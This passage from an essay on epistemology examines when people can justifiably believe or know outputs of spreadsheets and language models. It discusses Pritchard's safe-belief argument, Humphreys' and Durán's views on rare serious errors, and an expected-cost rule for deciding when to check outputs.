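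On Silva's principle, a low error rate could justify believing a spreadsheet total, because the function's purpose is to add correctly. Whether it could also justify believing a language model depends on what counts as the model working properly. A believable falsehood is not a malfunction if the model's purpose is to continue text plausibly, but it is if the purpose is to answer correctly, as the developers of an assistant presumably intend.

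The principle has a strange consequence for machines that nobody designed. Suppose a lottery machine came into existence by accident but rejected odd numbers as well as a designed one. Silva must accept that a person could then be highly confident that an odd-numbered ticket lost, but could not justifiably believe it. He thinks this seems less strange on reflection. Someone who found Baron's alien recipe device would be in a similar position, because she could measure its success but not discover its purpose.

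### Pritchard's case against trusting generative AI

Pritchard applies safe belief to generative AI, which includes language models and programs that describe images. His argument runs as follows:

1. To trust a source is to rely on it to be right.
2. Such reliance is appropriate only if the source could not easily be wrong.
3. Knowledge also requires a belief that could not easily be false.
4. Generative AI is usually right, but could easily be wrong.
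5. So it is not trustworthy, and a person who simply trusts it doesn't gain knowledge.

He supports the second step with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He says nobody should trust it, although it is statistically reliable. He thinks this is also why parachutists carry a second parachute.

The example doesn't separate safety from probability very well, because a 1% chance of death is far too high for most jumpers anyway. Two such parachutes that failed independently would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. A better test would be a parachute that nearly fails on every jump but fails only once in a million. A jumper could still refuse it, reasoning that the record came from calm days and that a slightly stronger wind might make it fail. But if the failure rate already covered every wind she might meet, it would be much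 less obvious that the near-failures should worry her.

For the fourth step, Pritchard points out that generative AI fabricates information, including sources that don't exist. He adds that it may describe one of two images correctly and the other wrongly, even when people can't see any difference between them. The study he cites for this is from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Also, if someone has to search for a change that misleads the program, finding one doesn't show that an ordinary photograph could easily have misled it.

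Pritchard attributes the problem to "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon. A human expert who makes a mistake was at least trying to be accurate. Generative AI gives true answers by default because it imitates experts, he argues, but nothing in it is concerned with truth, so it also gives false ones in surprising ways. As evidence, he notes that chatbots usually withdraw a false claim as soon as a user challenges it.

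However, models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining, with guessing rates from 4% to 59% on Artificial Analysis's test. Developers can evidently change how often "indifference" leads to a false answer, whatever that indifference is. Pritchard limits his conclusion to current generative AI and leaves open that developers might fix the problem.

### From some fabrications to this answer

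A model that sometimes fabricates could easily be wrong about something. It doesn't follow that it could easily be wrong about the question in front of it. The per-input error probability, e(x), helps to show why. These figures for one model are invented:

| Question | e(x) for this wording | Average over similar wordings |
|---|---|---|
| A famous physicist's birthday | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| The largest cost increase in March | 0% | 25% |
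| A local councillor's birthday | 60% | 60% |

The model would almost never get the physicist's birthday wrong, however the user phrased the question. If it gives the correct birthday for the councillor, that is partly luck, and another run would probably give a wrong date.

The model always answers the question about costs correctly when it is worded this way, so repeating it would not reveal any errors, but a quarter of the answers to similar wordings are wrong. Whether the bookkeeper's belief is safe depends on how easily she might have worded the question differently. She could easily have got a wrong answer if she types the question afresh every month, but perhaps not if she has used the same saved prompt for a year.

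So some outputs of generative AI seem to be safe. Pritchard could reply that the user trusts the model as a source, so its errors on other questions count too. Defenders of safe belief make the same reply about prime numbers, but they then have to say which questions are similar enough to count. The belief about this physicist's birthday is still safe if only other famous physicists' birthdays count, but not if every factual question does. The generality problem therefore arises whether we ask if a source is usually right or if it could easily be wrong.

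He might also say that the user can't tell the stable questions from the unstable ones. That is a good reason for her to be careful, but it doesn't make a stable answer unsafe, because whether a belief could easily have been false doesn't depend on whether the believer can tell.

A model that samples tokens at random from its whole vocabulary always has some chance of picking a wrong one. If that means it could "easily" go wrong, as it does for the lottery balls, then no sampled answer is safe, even with an error probability of one in a trillion. If it doesn't, then the size of the chance matters, and Pritchard needs a reason to treat a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance differently.

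Pritchard doesn't think people should stop using these systems. Someone who checks a model's answer against independent evidence can gain knowledge from it, because her belief then rests on more than the model's output. The bookkeeper, for example, can know the cash figure if she compares it with the ledger.

### Whether faulty software passes

The bookkeeper's formula is right whenever a month has no more than 39 entries. In a month with 12, it would take 28 more entries to make the total wrong, so her belief in the total is safe. In a month with exactly 39, one more invoice would have made it wrong. If a supplier's invoice could easily have arrived a day earlier, then by Pritchard's standard she doesn't know her total, even though the formula is deterministic and has always given the right total so far.

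Other software has fragile outputs too. Amazon's address-record program worked until one copy ran into unusual delays, and that change in timing was enough to make it fail. Excel, however, gives the right weekday for 10 February 2020, and no small change in circumstances would alter that, because the fault in its calendar is in 1900, 120 years earlier.

Pritchard's standard therefore separates safe outputs from unsafe ones, whether they come from conventional software or a language model. Conventional software probably meets it more often, because users can usually say where the software's safe range ends. But if one known fault made every output of a program unsafe, hardly anyone could gain knowledge from a spreadsheet.

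### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 lecture, Paul Humphreys raised a different objection to relying on error rates. He argued that a few very bad errors can show that a system is unreliable, even if they are too rare to change its error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates this with a program that identifies suspects from photographs and has an excellent record, but then places an innocent person at a crime scene. According to Humphreys, this one error could justify no longer considering the program reliable. Durán also cites the failure of Ariane 5, whose software had worked on every Ariane 4 flight.

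An error can be "serious" because it does great harm, such as destroying a rocket, or because it is so glaring that it casts doubt on everything else the source says. Humphreys has at least the second sense in mind, since he says that bad enough errors undermine the belief that a source knows what it is talking about. If an accountant says that a firm's debts are part of its income, a client has reason to doubt her other advice, even if the remark did no harm. This inference is usually sound for people, because one misunderstanding tends to cause many mistakes. It is weaker for language models, which can miscount the letters in a word and still do well on difficult mathematics.

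Durán defends computational reliabilism against this challenge by separating random errors from systematic ones. His main tool is the "anti-epistemic bad luck condition", which involves running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the algorithm makes the same serious error in independent runs, the error is almost certainly systematic. If it doesn't, the first error may have been bad luck, and people can still treat the algorithm as reliable.

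This works best for a deterministic program with a rare outside disturbance, such as radiation flipping a bit in memory. An ordinary fault produces the same wrong output every time, while the flipped bit almost certainly won't recur. But Durán also lists race conditions as random errors. Amazon's race condition would probably not have recurred on a second run either, but it was a fault engineers could find and repair.

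For a language model, a second run shows much less. Suppose 1% of inputs have an error probability of 0.5 and the rest have one of 0.005. After one serious error, there is about an even chance that the input is one of the bad ones:

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.50

If a second run gives the right answer, that chance falls only to about a third. It takes five right answers in a row to bring it down to 3%. Errors that vary by chance can also share a cause. A model that invents a different dissertation title each time has the same underlying problem on every run.

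An error that recurs when the question is rerun is also hard to interpret. At temperature zero, a model may repeat an error simply because its arithmetic is repeatable. The repetition shows that the error is tied to that exact input, but not how many other wordings would produce it. The rerun test would reveal more about language models if testers ran each question many times, in several wordings, and estimated e(x) instead of sorting errors into two kinds.

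A reviewer of Durán's paper, citing Ariane 5, pointed out that a rerun isn't always possible and that it would seem wrong to dismiss such a loss just because the error was random. Durán answers that Ariane 5 involved relying on the wrong evidence of reliability, a problem he treats separately.

He proposes other responses to systematic errors. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should stop relying on the program until it works in the new conditions. If better evidence of reliability becomes available, they should use it. If nobody knew what evidence was missing, users have to depend on people to notice. His example is NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, which a doctor could have discovered by checking her history.

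These are sensible responses to an error, but we can't use them to estimate how likely the next one is. Durán concedes that they won't cover every case. He also replies that Humphreys seems to expect more certainty than any theory can provide, and that a serious error for one group of patients needn't count against a program's results for everyone else. That seems right, provided users can tell which group they are in.

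### What an expected-cost comparison settles

Someone with a decision to make might ignore all of this. To decide whether to check an output, she needs only the chance of an error, its cost if she misses it, and the cost of checking. If a check catches every error, it is worth doing when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose two systems each err on 0.1% of outputs, and checking an output takes the bookkeeper an hour, worth $40. An error costs $10 with the first system and $1 million with the second.

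| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Cost of an error | $10 | $1 million |
| Expected cost without checking | $0.01 | $1,000 |
| Cost of checking | $40 | $40 |
| Average gain from checking | −$39.99 | $960 |

She should check all of the second system's outputs and none of the first's. An hour's check of an output from the first system would cost more than an error in it, even if she were certain there was one. Checking the second system's outputs saves money on average unless its error rate is below 1 in 25,000. Even a check that missed 60% of errors would save $400 on average, well above its $40 cost.

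The same comparison properly weights Humphreys's rare errors. Suppose a third system also errs once in 1,000 outputs. Of every 1,000 errors, 999 cost $10 each and one costs $1 million. The expected cost is about $1.01 per output, and 99% of that comes from the $1 million error, which occurs once in a million outputs and so hardly affects the error rate. Testers who saw no errors in 4,600 trials would have learned almost nothing about it. And if losing $1 million would bankrupt the firm, the expected cost understates how much she should want to avoid that error.

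She doesn't need to know the exact error rate to do this calculation. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 1,000, and she can use that for a single decision. If she has reason to think this month's ledger is unusual, she should use her best estimate of e(x) for that ledger instead.

Zhao accepts that a ticket holder can know from the long odds that she is *unlikely* to win. In the same way, the bookkeeper could know from good test results that a summary is very likely right. That is enough for her to decide what to check, so she doesn't have to solve the lottery problem first.

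It leaves open whether she may believe that the summary *is* right, and tell others so. Suppose the summary lists a customer as late in paying, and the owner asks her whether that's true. If the model is reliable for ledgers like hers, Goldman's view lets her believe it and say "yes". Smith would want her to say "very probably", unless a mistake by the model would call for an explanation. Pritchard would say she doesn't know until she checks the ledger. All three could agree that the chance of an error is 0.1% and that a polite reminder to the customer is worth sending.
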